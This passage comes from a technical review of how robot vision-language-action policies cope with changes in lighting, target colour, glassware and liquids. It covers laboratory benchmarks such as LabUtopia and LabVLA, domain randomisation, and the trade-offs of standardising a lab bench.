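Only π0.5 achieved 90 to 100% success under every lighting change, although Yang and colleagues summarise the models as robust to lighting at that level. They also report that new backgrounds and table textures reduced success by less than 5%. How much of π0's failure came from the lighting is unclear, because the comparison has no matching scores for the unchanged scene and π0 was weak in general. It completed only 5% of the full benchmark's 120 tasks under ordinary lighting. Even π0.5 completed only 28% of them, so unfamiliar tasks hindered it much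 more than lighting changes did.

Lighting changes did no harm in the newest of these benchmarks, *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned π0, π0.5 and a third VLA, X-VLA, on 16,000 simulated demonstrations of 80 household tasks with a two-armed robot, then altered 12 of the tasks. Under visual changes (lighting, blur and small random shifts of the image), success rose by 3 to 4 points, a rise the researchers attribute partly to chance. New surface materials, furniture textures and objects lowered success by at most 1 point, and reworded instructions lowered it by 6 to 8. Across all 80 tasks, obstacles in the arm's path lowered success by 9 to 13 points.

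One of RoboPRO's changes replaced the target with an object that had not appeared in training, which is fairly similar to a laboratory receiving a new kind of bottle. This lowered π0.5's score by less than 1 point. But the training demonstrations had already included different versions of the objects, and a laboratory that has only bought one brand of bottle would not have that variety in its data.

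### A darker room on a real bench

In a simulator, a lighting change alters the image directly, but on a real bench the camera adjusts to the light first. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, 2026) shows how much difference this can make. Cowling trained four policies (π0.5, SmolVLA and two smaller models, ACT and Diffusion Policy) on the same 50 demonstrations. The robot, a low-cost SO-101 arm with one fixed camera and one on the wrist, had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each policy made ten attempts in ordinary room light, averaging 519 lux at the workspace, and ten more the next day with the lamps off and the windows screened, at 45 lux.

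The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, and none of them gained or lost more than one success in ten. Low light probably made little difference because both cameras were on automatic exposure, which lets in light for longer when a scene is dark. Although the room was 11.5 times darker, the average brightness of the recorded video fell by only 3% on the fixed camera and 19% on the wrist camera. The policies therefore never had to work from dark images, and the experiment does not show that they could. Cowling did not repeat the test with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is unconfirmed.

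In normal light, at about the same lux as the training recordings, the fixed camera's images were warmer than the training images and 47% more saturated. The low-light images were closer to the training images in colour. A light meter would have missed the colour change in normal light, so keeping a laboratory's lamps at a constant brightness does not necessarily keep the robot's input constant.

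Forty attempts in each condition are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. Cowling puts the probability of a loss of at least 20 points at 2.4%, and of at least 10 points at 19%. He also accidentally ran one block of ten attempts twice, ten minutes apart. Both blocks had seven successes, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about what chance would produce. Many real-robot results in this field rest on blocks of ten, and a difference of one or two successes between such blocks is very weak evidence of a real effect.

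A camera's automatic adjustment does not correct for every lighting change. *Ego Guidance* (2026) tested a real robot moving a cucumber under dimmed white light and a coloured lamp that cycled 1.5 times a second. Success with π0.5 dropped to 7 out of 10, while the paper's own model succeeded 9 times. A camera presumably has more trouble correcting for a changing light than for a steady one. *Color Equivariant Representations Enable Illumination Robust Diffusion Policies* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy whose image network gives the same output when the whole picture becomes brighter or darker. This policy matched an ordinary diffusion policy on unaltered images and beat it in every altered lighting condition, including on a real Franka FR3 arm, so the lighting changes must have reduced the ordinary policy's performance.

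Changing the camera's exposure does not help when a cap is a new colour. The camera adjusts the whole picture, so it can correct for a dim room or an overall tint, but not for a single cap that is white instead of blue.

### When the target itself changes colour

The three later benchmarks' reassuring results for lighting and background changes do not apply to a bottle with a new cap. LIBERO-Plus leaves the target object unchanged, RoboLab kept its banana yellow, and RoboPRO changed the target only by replacing it with another object.

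Results were much worse in the clearest recent test of target colour. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for two real robots on 43 and 100 recorded demonstrations. When the researchers recoloured the objects, success was 0% on both robots. They then added copies of the same recordings to the training data, in which a video model had changed the colours, materials or backgrounds but kept the original movements. Success on the recoloured objects rose to 42.9% on one robot and 47.5% on the other. Because the copies contained no new movements, the original policies had evidently failed because their training data lacked visual variety, not because they lacked a skill needed to pick up the objects.

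Kim and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, without altered copies, and it succeeded in 82.3% of a sample of LIBERO-Plus tests. This result is only loosely comparable with those from the real robots, because the simulated model was trained on 1,693 demonstrations. Still, a model can score well on a benchmark that never recolours the target and fail completely when the target's colour changes.

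The effect also varies widely between tasks. *BridgeVLA++* (2026) gives results for RVT-2, the successor to RVT, on THE COLOSSEUM's tasks. Recolouring the target lowered success at closing a box from 93% to 70%. Success at throwing a basketball into a hoop fell only from 100% to 99%, and success at closing a laptop rose from 86% to 89%. An average over tasks would hide the large drop on the box task. *Track4Action* (2026) reports that a real robot succeeded at folding a towel in 40% of trials with the training colour and 20% with a new one, but each figure comes from only about ten trials, so the difference could be chance.

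Some tests keep the colour and change the object. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced a red apple with a red block in the same place, and policies often tried to pick up the block. π0.5 correctly left it alone in 85% of trials in simple scenes, but in cluttered scenes with new layouts it too reached for the wrong objects. If a laboratory robot behaves the same way, it might pick up the wrong bottle because the cap is familiar, which could be as dangerous as failing on an unfamiliar cap.

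Separating recognition from movement does not remove the problem. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) traced the strong colour bias of one such system, MOKA, to two stages. The model that plans the task described the same block as a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block". The recognition stage that received these descriptions also had colour biases, so the errors added up.

Completely new objects are a harder test, because their shape changes as well. Wen, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *ROSA*, trained a VLA to move fruit with a real WidowX arm and a single camera, then gave it ten attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks:

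| Task | Standard training | ROSA |
|---|---|---|
| New cube onto a plate | 50% | 90% |
| Strawberry into a new box | 40% | 80% |
| New cube into a new box | 20% | 80% |
| Strawberry into a bowl, with distracting objects | 60% | 90% |

The ROSA version had also been trained on recordings of the arm moving at random, from which it learned to estimate the position of its own gripper. In simulation, these recordings helped just as much when they showed unrelated scenes. The standard model's difficulty with new objects therefore seems to have come partly from poor aim, not only from failing to recognise them. For example, a robot that misses a bottle with a new cap may have identified it correctly.

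### How much of the problem remains

Better models explain some of the difference between the poor results of 2024 and the good ones of 2026. PerAct learned its visual processing from a few demonstrations, whereas π0.5 had extensive pretraining. RoboLab gives the fairest comparison between generations, because π0 and π0.5 were both trained on DROID and tested in the same scenes. The newer model performed far better under altered lighting. But the studies also differ in other ways, including the number of cameras, the variety in the training data and the severity of the changes, so nobody can attribute the whole improvement to better models.

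The other main reason is that the researchers changed different things. A different wall or tablecloth alters parts of the picture that the robot can ignore. A dimmer lamp alters the whole picture but preserves most of the contrasts between objects. A new colour on the target alters the object the robot has to find, and possibly the shortcut it relies on. This would explain why OpenVLA-OFT lost only 5 points with new backgrounds, while the robots in Kim and colleagues' tests failed on recoloured targets.

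Real changes also tend to happen together. A new supplier may send bottles with a different cap, label and height in the same week that someone moves the camera. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that they did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. In *TGM-VLA* (2026), the best model succeeded 68.8% of the time on average across THE COLOSSEUM's test conditions, but 24.3% of the time with all the changes applied at once, up from 6.4% for PerAct in 2024.

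For the newest policies, ordinary changes in lighting and background are a fairly small problem, provided that the cameras stay where they were. There is less evidence about changes to the target's colour. The 0% result comes from policies fine-tuned on at most 100 demonstrations. A model such as π0.5 might do much better, but none of the three later benchmarks tested it on a target that differed only in colour, so a laboratory can't assume that it will keep working if, for example, the buffer arrives with white caps.

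## What makes laboratories harder than other places for learned robots?

Most objects in household robot tests, such as bananas, cups and towels, are opaque, stay the same colour during a task and look different from one another. Labware often has none of these properties. Clear glass shows whatever is behind it, a liquid may change colour because the experiment is working, and two bottles that look the same may hold an acid and a buffer. Recordings of robots doing laboratory work are also scarce, so a model has had little chance to learn how to handle these cases.

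### Clear glass

A clear beaker has hardly any colour or texture of its own, so its appearance depends on the lighting and on the background visible through it. Swapping a white bench mat for a blue one changes how every beaker on the bench looks. A robot looking for a banana can ignore the tabletop, so good results with new backgrounds in household tests may not carry over to laboratory glassware.

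*TransGraspNet* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that background textures leak into the outline a standard recognition network draws around a vessel, leaving blurred edges or holes. On photographs of laboratory glassware, the standard network scored 48.2 out of 100 for edge accuracy. Additions that focused the network on edges raised the score to 65.3.

Depth cameras also have trouble with glass. They commonly project infrared light onto a scene and measure distance from the light that returns. Glass lets much of that light through and reflects some of it like a mirror, so the camera may record nothing, or the distance to the bench behind the beaker. To measure true distances in 200 scenes, Hu and colleagues had to coat the vessels in opaque black. Compared with those measurements, a network that corrects the camera's readings still had a root-mean-square error of 25.4 mm. Their improved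 version had an error of 18.1 mm, roughly the width of a test tube.

Depth errors like these can make grasps fail. *MIR-Depth* (2026) compares several correction methods on a real robot's camera images. With three of the older methods, the planned grasps hit the tabletop or missed hollow containers. *DCIRNet* (2025) reports that grasp planning failed entirely on fully transparent objects without depth correction, and that correction improved grasp success on transparent and reflective objects by 44%. Many learned policies use only ordinary camera images, which avoids depth errors, but reflections can still cause problems. *BioProVLA-Agent* (2026), which describes a low-cost robot for biology laboratories, says that lighting changes, reflections, background clutter and overexposure can stop a policy from locating tubes and bottles.

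Recognising glassware is manageable if the training photographs contain it. In *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance*, Ding, Qian and colleagues (2026) built LabGlass-IS, a dataset of 3,485 photographs of real laboratory glassware in 21 categories, with 6,099 items outlined by hand. They scored networks from 0 to 100 on how well they found each vessel and how closely they outlined it. Their own network scored 82.2, but the small standard network they started from scored 81.3 after training on the same photographs. A system that relied on FastSAM, a general-purpose pretrained model, for the outlines scored 52.1. FastSAM sometimes outlined the wrong object even when it had an accurate box around the right one. The researchers say this is probably because chemical glassware is rare in its training data.

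The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the score of 82.2 doesn't show how the network would do in another laboratory. A good outline also doesn't guarantee a good position estimate. Ding and colleagues estimated where each vessel stood by combining views from a moving camera, and were off by 38 mm on average and 60.5 mm at worst, mostly in depth. With a generous safety box around each vessel, that was accurate enough for the arm to reach its goal without touching anything in 14 of 15 trials. But gripping a vial requires far better accuracy, and the researchers say the system does not yet support fine manipulation.

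### From coloured to clear liquids

A robot can find a coloured liquid in a glass by comparing an image of the glass with one taken when it was empty. This method, called background subtraction, fails with clear water because the two images are too similar. The only visible sign of a perfectly clear liquid is how it bends light.

Narasimhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Transparent Liquid Segmentation for Robotic Pouring*, tested whether a network trained on coloured water could identify clear water. They filmed 15 pours of green water and trained the network to mark the liquid, randomly changing the images' brightness, contrast and hue. This is a simple form of domain randomisation, which varies features during training so that a model does not depend on them. On 133 images of clear water, the average overlap between the marked area and the true one (the area they share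 divided by the area they cover together) was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect.

The random colour changes failed because they only turned green water into water of other colours. Changing a liquid from green to clear removes the colour cue altogether, unlike changing a cap from blue to white. To detect clear liquid, the network would have had to learn about refraction, which its training did not require.

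The researchers trained a second network to redraw the green-water images as clear-water ones, with the liquid in the same place. Because the liquid hadn't moved, the outlines from the green-water images could serve as labels for the redrawn ones. A network trained on the redrawn images reached an overlap of 0.72. Training on a small number of real clear-water images, labelled by hand, also worked. With 22 images the overlap was 0.50, and with 220 it was 0.79.

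With the redrawn images, a real robot poured clear water to within 0.94% of the cup's height on average, or about 1.3 mm. It did worse with green water and background subtraction (3.38%), because that method counted splashes as part of the liquid and stopped the pour early. So clear liquids are not necessarily harder once the training data include them. The set-up made the task easier, though. The camera was directly in front of a cup in a known place, and the robot always poured for about a second before relying on the network, which made mistakes when the cup was empty. A network trained on a single cup also did somewhat worse on seven new ones, with an overlap of 0.65.

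Estimating a liquid's volume is harder than finding its level. *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting* (Schober, Güldenring and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on 5,451 photographs of liquids in 12 common laboratory containers. Its volume estimates were wrong by 17% on average, or 9% when it was also given the container's capacity. When the full system tried to pour 30 mL, the typical error was 21.4 mL over 20 attempts, and the researchers conclude that it is "not suitable for precise laboratory experiments". Poor vision caused only part of the error. The robot also didn't check the level while pouring. It estimated the starting volume, then carried out a movement chosen from a library of simulated pours, whereas Narasimhan and colleagues' robot checked the level about ten times a second.

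### When colour is the result

Some experiments use colour as the measurement. In *Organa* (Darvish, Skreta and colleagues, 2024), a chemistry robot added vinegar and baking soda to red-cabbage solution, a natural pH indicator. The solution starts dark purple and turns bright pink with acid and blue with a base. In another experiment, the robot kept adding water to a solid and used a camera to judge from the mixture's cloudiness when everything had dissolved.

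A laboratory can't simply train its networks to ignore colour. The software that locates a beaker should give the same answer whether the solution inside is purple, pink or blue, but the software that reads the result has to tell those colours apart. A single network trained with random colours for everything might get better at locating the beaker but become useless at reading the result. The colour also changes partway through a task, so if all the training photographs show the solution before the reaction, the robot has to handle an unfamiliar object whenever the reaction succeeds.

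Some laboratory vessels look identical but have different uses. Darvish and colleagues' electrochemistry set-up had two small beakers, one for the test solution and one for measuring pH. The robot located both, and the software then prompted the user to specify what each was for. Better vision could not have determined this, just as pretraining cannot teach a model which of two identical bottles holds the buffer.

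### Why robot data contain so little laboratory work

Laboratory demonstrations are expensive to record, which makes it hard to add thousands of examples of pipettes and centrifuges to general robot datasets. Ren and colleagues, who built LabVLA, explain that the recordings need specialised instruments, calibrated hardware, supervision by someone who knows the procedure, and strict safety measures. Mistakes can also do more harm in a laboratory. If a robot drops a sponge in a kitchen, someone can put it back, but an error in a biology laboratory can damage samples, contaminate the workspace or interrupt an experiment, as *Pipette* points out.

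Laboratory models therefore often have to learn from few demonstrations. *Pipette* provides 30 human demonstrations for each of its 12 simulated tasks, whereas the household benchmark RoboPRO had about 200 per task. With 30 demonstrations per task, SmolVLA succeeded in 40.4% of trials on average and π0 in 37.3%. Ren and colleagues avoided some of the work of collecting laboratory demonstrations by generating them in simulation.

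### LabVLA on a simulated bench

Ren and colleagues tested LabVLA and eight other VLAs on LabUtopia, a laboratory simulator and set of test tasks. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LabUtopia*, describe how it works. A simulated arm handles beakers, flasks and instruments, and a task counts as a success only if the final state lasts for two seconds. By default the robot gets no depth images, since accurate depth readings of clear objects are hard to obtain on a real bench. (*LabRobFail* (2026) adds deliberate faults to these simulated scenes to test whether models can recognise them.)

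There were six tasks, each with 120 episodes under familiar conditions and 120 under changed ones. The table gives success rates in %, with the familiar setting first, for the six models with the highest averages apart from InternVLA-A1:

| Model | Average of six tasks | Picking up | Pouring | Transporting a beaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabVLA | 71.1 → 70.0 | 49.2 → 48.3 | 43.3 → 34.2 | 85.8 → 85.8 |
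| π0 | 63.3 → 63.2 | 21.7 → 19.2 | 37.5 → 38.3 | 86.7 → 88.3 |
| X-VLA | 57.5 → 52.9 | 27.5 → 27.5 | 45.0 → 25.0 | 83.3 → 67.5 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 52.5 → 50.0 | 40.8 → 33.3 | 0 → 0 | 69.2 → 66.7 |
| π0.5 | 52.4 → 52.1 | 38.3 → 30.0 | 29.2 → 29.2 | 90.0 → 85.8 |
| SmolVLA | 52.2 → 53.1 | 15.8 → 11.7 | 0.8 → 1.7 | 85.8 → 89.2 |

The averages barely changed. LabVLA's fell by 1.1 points, and X-VLA's fell the most, by 4.6. Individual tasks varied more, and the largest drop on any task was X-VLA's on pouring, from 45.0% to 25.0%.

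Some of these differences could be luck. If a robot succeeds in a proportion p₁ of 120 episodes in one setting and p₂ of 120 in the other, the standard error of the difference is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/120 + p₂(1 − p₂)/120 )

For X-VLA's pouring, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points, so the fall of 20 points is 3.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand comparisons. Across the test's 54 comparisons (nine models on six tasks), the probability of at least one such gap rises to about 5%, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. For LabVLA's pouring, the standard error is 6.3 points and the fall is 9.2, or 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 21, so LabVLA may have lost nothing or about as much as X-VLA. The two falls differ by 10.8 points,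 with a standard error of 8.7, so the difference is too small to establish that LabVLA's pouring is more robust than X-VLA's.

The cause of X-VLA's fall is also unclear, because the changed setting alters the placement of objects, their appearance or the scene, and Ren and colleagues report one combined score. Li and colleagues describe new types of container and bench surface for picking up, new button colours for operating a heater, and new target locations for transporting. None of these changes isolates the effect of vessel or liquid colour. The changes also did not always make a task harder. One model, InternVLA-A1, opened doors in 38.3% of familiar episodes and 63.3% of changed ones, a rise of four standard errors.

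LabVLA's average may have held up because its simulated training data varied the scenes so much, as Ren and colleagues suggest, but π0's average fell by only 0.1 points without those data. Li and colleagues had earlier tested two smaller policies, Diffusion Policy and ACT, on the same six tasks, with 60 episodes each. Diffusion Policy dropped from 67.5% to 15.0% at transporting a beaker, so the changes were not trivial, but ACT dropped only from 77.5% to 73.3%. The benchmark's training set already mixes containers and surfaces, so a policy may be able to cope with the changed setting without special data.

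New vessel sizes reduced success much more. When Li and colleagues trained the two policies on vessels of several sizes and tested them on other sizes, ACT's success rate fell from 31.2% to 1.7% at picking up and from 25.6% to zero at pouring. When a laboratory changes supplier, a different bottle height may therefore be a bigger problem than a different cap.

### Fragile or simply unreliable

A model whose success rate barely drops when conditions change is not necessarily robust, because it may do poorly in both settings. GR00T N1.5 never succeeded at pouring in familiar conditions, so its success rate could not drop. LabVLA is a less extreme case, since it failed at picking about half the time in both settings. By contrast, X-VLA was fragile at pouring and lost nearly half of its successes when the conditions changed.

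Keeping the bench constant helps if a robot works well under familiar conditions but is unreliable elsewhere. It won't make a robot dependable if the robot fails half the time on the bench it trained for, and a test that only compares familiar and unfamiliar conditions will miss that problem.

Moderate success rates also multiply. Suppose a procedure requires LabVLA to pick up a vessel, pour from it and transport a beaker, all under changed conditions. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing all three is

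0.483 × 0.342 × 0.858 ≈ 0.14

or about one run in seven. With the rates for familiar conditions, the same calculation gives 18%. Most of the failures would therefore happen even if nothing in the laboratory had changed.

The 14% is only a rough estimate. LabUtopia's pouring and transporting tasks both begin with picking up a container, so the calculation counts that step more than once. Leaving out the separate picking task raises the estimate to 29%. The picking test also seems harder than the picking in the other tasks, since LabVLA succeeds at transporting beakers 85.8% of the time but passes the picking test only 48.3% of the time. One likely reason is that the picking test uses several types of container. The steps are probably not independent either. A beaker gripped slightly off-centre is harder to pour from, which would lower the figure, while failures that cluster in the same difficult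 scenes would raise it. But if each step keeps its measured success rate, the whole chain can succeed at most 34.2% of the time, which is the rate for pouring, the least successful step.

Li and colleagues measured a similar decline by running long tasks rather than calculating it by multiplication. In a seven-step beaker-cleaning task, ACT's success rate fell from 99.3% at the first step to 1.6% at the last, which they attribute to accumulating errors.

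A successful pour in LabUtopia may not be good enough for an experiment either. To succeed, the robot must tilt the container far enough over the target, return it upright and keep it stable, but it doesn't have to deliver a particular volume. Ren and colleagues note that LabVLA gets no feedback on the liquid level, so even the 34.2% may include pours that would spoil a measurement.

### LabVLA on a real bench

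LabVLA did considerably better on physical hardware. Ren and colleagues ran it on a Franka arm with four tasks: shaking a liquid, pouring one, operating a magnetic stirrer, and plugging and unplugging a funnel. For each task they collected 50 demonstrations, with the target object and its final position varying within a 5 × 5 cm area. They then tested positions inside and outside that area, with and without unrelated objects on the bench, for 50 attempts per task and condition. They compared LabVLA with π0.5 and DreamZero, another robot model (success in %):

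| Position | Bench | LabVLA, pouring | LabVLA, all tasks | DreamZero, all tasks | π0.5, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside training area | Clear | 86 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| Inside training area | Cluttered | 78 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 76.5 |
| Outside training area | Clear | 76 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Outside training area | Cluttered | 72 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 71.5 |

LabVLA and DreamZero were about equal, and π0.5 was slightly behind. With both a new position and clutter, LabVLA's average fell by 12.5 points. The standard error is about 4 points, so the effect is clearer than it was in the simulator. LabVLA's fall in pouring, from 86% to 72%, is less certain because it is based on 50 attempts per condition.

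The real arm's pouring task was itself a short chain of picking up the container, pouring and putting it down. The arm succeeded in 72 to 86% of attempts, far above the 14% calculated from the simulator's rates. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the real robot had 50 demonstrations on the bench where it was tested and a small range of positions to learn. A learned policy can apparently become fairly good at one procedure on one bench while remaining poor at handling varied containers.

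The hardware trial tested LabVLA with clutter and with objects a few centimetres out of place. None of its four conditions changed the labware, liquid or lighting, so it gives no estimate of how LabVLA would perform if the liquid turned from clear to pink or the next bottle had a different cap.

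## Can better training or a more controlled bench prevent the failures?

A laboratory can train its network on so much variety that a white cap is no longer unfamiliar, which requires more data and computing. Alternatively, it can give up some flexibility and arrange the bench so that the robot never has to handle a white cap.

### Varying the training data

Ren and colleagues took the first approach with RoboGenesis, the software that generated LabVLA's simulated demonstrations. RoboGenesis stores a procedure as an ordered list of skills, such as picking up one beaker, pouring into another, placing it on a hot plate and pressing a button. Once the scene and the procedure have passed automatic checks, it runs the procedure many times and applies domain randomisation. It can vary six things:

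- the layout of the workspace
- unrelated objects on the bench
- the position and angle of the cameras
- the vessels and instruments, which it swaps for compatible ones
- the brightness, colour and background of the lighting
- the exact positions of the objects

It also rewords the written instruction. Whoever collects the data chooses which variations to switch on.

Randomization "never rewrites the experiment", so the source beaker stays the source beaker and the heat button stays on the heater. Without this rule, a random change could put the liquid in a different beaker while the instruction stayed the same, and the network would learn to pair the instruction with the wrong movement.

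To find out whether the data would help a model other than their own, Ren and colleagues used them to fine-tune X-VLA and tested it on five of the LabUtopia tasks (success in %, without and then with the extra data):

| Task | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 27.5 → 26.7 | 27.5 → 31.7 |
| Opening a door | 65.0 → 69.2 | 59.2 → 63.3 |
| Pouring | 45.0 → 59.2 | 25.0 → 65.0 |
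| Heating a beaker | 25.8 → 68.3 | 39.2 → 65.0 |
| Transporting a beaker | 83.3 → 98.3 | 67.5 → 90.0 |
| Average | 49.3 → 64.3 | 43.7 → 63.0 |

The average rose by 15.0 percentage points in familiar conditions and 19.3 in changed ones. Most of that is a general improvement in skill, since it appears in both conditions. Only the 4.3-point difference between the two gains suggests greater robustness. Its standard error is about 3.6 points, so chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in four. The clearest evidence of robustness is in pouring, where X-VLA's 20-point loss disappeared with the extra data.

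The comparison also can't show how much the randomisation contributed. The new data gave X-VLA its first examples of many laboratory tasks as well as more varied scenes, and no version of the test left the colours fixed. Ren and colleagues attribute the largest gains to the new kinds of contact with instruments. In their training notes, they report that a larger and more diverse data mixture raised LabVLA's success at transporting a beaker from 60% to 86%, although the smaller mixture had offered more varied scenes. They credit real-robot recordings with grasps closer to the task.

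Simulated demonstrations are easy to repeat but take substantial resources to set up. RoboGenesis draws on 2,947 three-dimensional models of objects, and the first stage of LabVLA's training ran on 24 A100 data-centre GPUs. The real arm still needed 50 demonstrations for each task. RoboGenesis also discards every failed run, so a robot can't learn from its data what to do after its gripper closes on nothing.

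Colour and lighting are easier to simulate than the handling of objects. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, argues that simulators remain unreliable for handling, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. RoboGenesis draws liquid as a coloured shape inside the vessel and moves the shape to the target when the pour succeeds, without simulating any flow. Training on such data can help a network cope with pink liquid without teaching it much about splashes.

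### What random colours do to the bottle model

The two-bottle model, with its score of w₁·3c + w₂·h, shows what randomising colour gains and loses. Suppose the laboratory recolours its training photographs so that every bottle, tall or squat, is equally likely to have a red or a blue label. The average loss on a tall bottle is then

½ ln(1 + e^(−(w₂ + 3w₁))) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−(w₂ − 3w₁)))

and the average for a squat bottle is the same. Any weight on colour now reduces the loss for one label colour and increases it by more for the other. With w₂ = 5, for example, raising w₁ from 0 to 1 increases the average loss from 0.007 to 0.064. Training that starts with both weights at zero therefore leaves w₁ there, because the red and blue examples pull it equally hard in opposite directions.

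The trained model uses only shape. At w₂ = 5, it gives the right answer a probability of 0.993 for every bottle, whether the label is red, blue or white. The original model gave the right answer a probability of only 0.018 for a tall bottle with a blue label.

Now suppose the laboratory starts buying acid and buffer in the same tall bottle, with a red label for acid and a blue one for buffer. The colour-blind model gives both a score of 5. A robot that uses this model to find a tall bottle may pick up either one with high confidence. If colour is also the laboratory's only hazard warning, the robot will miss the warning too.

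Retraining the model to tell acid from buffer won't help while the colours remain random. Shape is the same for both liquids and colour no longer predicts anything, so the best the model can do is give each a probability of 0.5. Its loss then can't fall below ln 2, or 0.693, which at least makes the mistake visible during training. Colour, which was a shortcut when the model had to identify shape, is the only evidence it has of the contents. With the true colours restored, a model with a colour weight of 5/3 gives the correct liquid a probability of 0.993 in both cases.

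### Choosing what the network should ignore

A useful test is to imagine changing one feature and leaving everything else alone. If the robot should still do exactly the same thing, the training data should vary that feature at random. If the robot should do something different, the data must keep the feature tied to the right answer. The result depends on the job:

| Feature | Locating and gripping a vessel | Choosing a reagent | Reading a colour change |
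|---|---|---|---|
| Bench surface and clutter | Vary | Vary | Vary |
| Cap colour | Vary | Vary only if a printed label or code identifies the contents | Vary |
| Liquid colour | Vary, and include clear liquid | Keep if it helps to identify the contents | Keep |
| Colour of the light | Vary | Vary, unless colour identifies the contents | Hold constant |
| Vessel height | Vary, with a new movement for each height | Vary, unless it identifies the contents | Vary |

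The table includes the colour of the light because a pink solution may look purple under a bluish lamp. Randomly changing the light's colour in training would then destroy the evidence that the network needs. A taller bottle requires a new movement, since the robot should still pick it up but has to reach higher. Recolouring old recordings, as Kim and colleagues did, can't supply that movement, but a simulator can by running the task again with the taller bottle.

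RoboGenesis's rule keeps the stored labels correct, because the software reads which beaker is the source from the procedure file, but the rule alone doesn't settle these choices. The network receives only the images, the instruction and the robot's own state. If two beakers differ only in the colour of their contents and the colours vary at random, the image no longer shows which one is the source, even though the label is still correct.

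One solution is to use two networks, one to find vessels regardless of colour and another to identify their contents. This is straightforward when a perception model feeds a conventional planner. It is harder with a VLA, which does both jobs in one network, so the laboratory may have to add a separate check of the contents before the robot pours.

### Sensing without a camera

Randomisation only makes a network less likely to depend on colour. Removing the camera rules it out. (Greyscale images don't, because a white cap is still brighter than a dark blue one.)

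*Accelerating Laboratory Automation Through Robot Skill Learning For Sample Scraping* (Pizzuto, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that scrapes powder from the inside of a vial, a job chemists do by hand to recover expensive samples. Its policy received the position of the scraper's tip in three dimensions and the force on it in three directions. The policy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how close the tip was to a target at the bottom of the vial and a penalty whenever the scraper lost contact with the wall.

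The real robot trained on a plastic vial, to avoid breaking glass while it learned, and then worked on a glass one. It scraped a 15-degree strip of the wall five times, put the scraper down, turned the vial and repeated the process until it had covered all 24 strips. It also handled two sizes of vial and two lengths of scraper. The change from plastic to glass affected this policy only through differences in shape, stiffness and friction, whereas it could have altered a camera image considerably. The evidence is thin, though. Pizzuto and colleagues show photographs of vials before and after scraping, and AIhub's *Accelerating laboratory automation through robot skill learning* (2022) reports that the robot removed most of the powder, which was flour.

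Without a camera, the robot depended on everything being in its place. In an early trial it knocked over a vial that stood outside a rack, and it could not detect that it had failed. The researchers then kept the vials in racks and made the arm return to its starting position if the vertical force became too high. Sometimes the scraper jammed in the vial and a person had to free it.

Force also doesn't reveal where the remaining powder is, so the next version of the robot has a camera again (Cetin, Pouli and Pizzuto, 2026, *Learning Adaptive Force Control for Contact-Rich Sample Scraping with Heterogeneous Materials*). Across five materials, this version recovered on average 75.3% as much as a human scientist, compared with 64.4% for a robot that always pushed with the same force. The test doesn't separate the benefit of the camera from that of adjusting the force.

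The camera made the system depend on colour again. The researchers made the spatula green so that software could delete green pixels and leave only the sample, but this would also delete a green sample. Even with colourless crystals, the filter reduced how much the software detected. With the spatula in view, it found 83% of the crystal area before filtering and 40% afterwards. Cetin and colleagues accept this because about 79% of what the software still marked was crystal, which was enough to direct the scraper.

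They trained their policy entirely in simulation, randomly varying the friction in the robot's joints and how firmly each particle stuck to the glass. Domain randomisation can therefore cover physical properties as well as appearance. The policy worked on the real robot without further training, but only after a correction. An earlier reward that penalised force had produced a push-and-pull motion that succeeded in the simulator but failed on the real arm, because the simulator left out static friction.

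### Controlling the bench

A laboratory can keep its bench within the training distribution instead of changing the network. Racks fix the positions of vials, standard labware fixes their size and appearance, and an enclosure with its own lamps fixes the light. Earlier results suggest that this would prevent substantial drops in performance. LabVLA did worse on a cluttered bench with objects outside its training area, and ACT's success rate at picking up vessels fell almost to zero when their sizes were new. Fixed lamps are not quite enough, since Cowling's images changed colour between sessions at about the same brightness, so someone also has to compare the recorded images with the training images.

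Printed markers are another option. A marker is a black-and-white pattern, often a square, that encodes a number. Conventional software can read the number and, given the marker's size, work out its position and angle from how it appears in the image. This doesn't require a trained network or depend on the colour of the cap. But the camera needs a clear view of the marker, which glare, spills or the gripper can block. And if a technician puts a marker on the wrong bottle, the robot will fetch the wrong liquid without flagging an error.

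The laboratory can control the bench by setting a purchasing rule for the supplier's white-capped bottles. It can refuse them, set them aside until someone has tested the robot on them, or transfer the buffer into its own blue-capped bottles. Transferring takes a technician's time and creates a new chance to mislabel a bottle.

The larger drawback is that a controlled bench suits only the work it was designed for. Michelle Lee of Medra AI told Nautilus that fixed tooling can make a manufacturing line very successful, "but a lab is not a manufacturing line". Lee has a commercial interest, since her company sells the alternative, but research does change from month to month, and each new vessel would need a new holder and perhaps a new round of approval. A laboratory that fixes every position, size and colour may not need a neural network, because a scripted arm could do the job.

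A laboratory also cannot standardise what is inside the vials. Cetin and colleagues prepared their samples by hand, and temperature and humidity changed how the same substance dried. The human scientist recovered 92.5% of the wet cornflour in one set of five trials and 82.1% in another.

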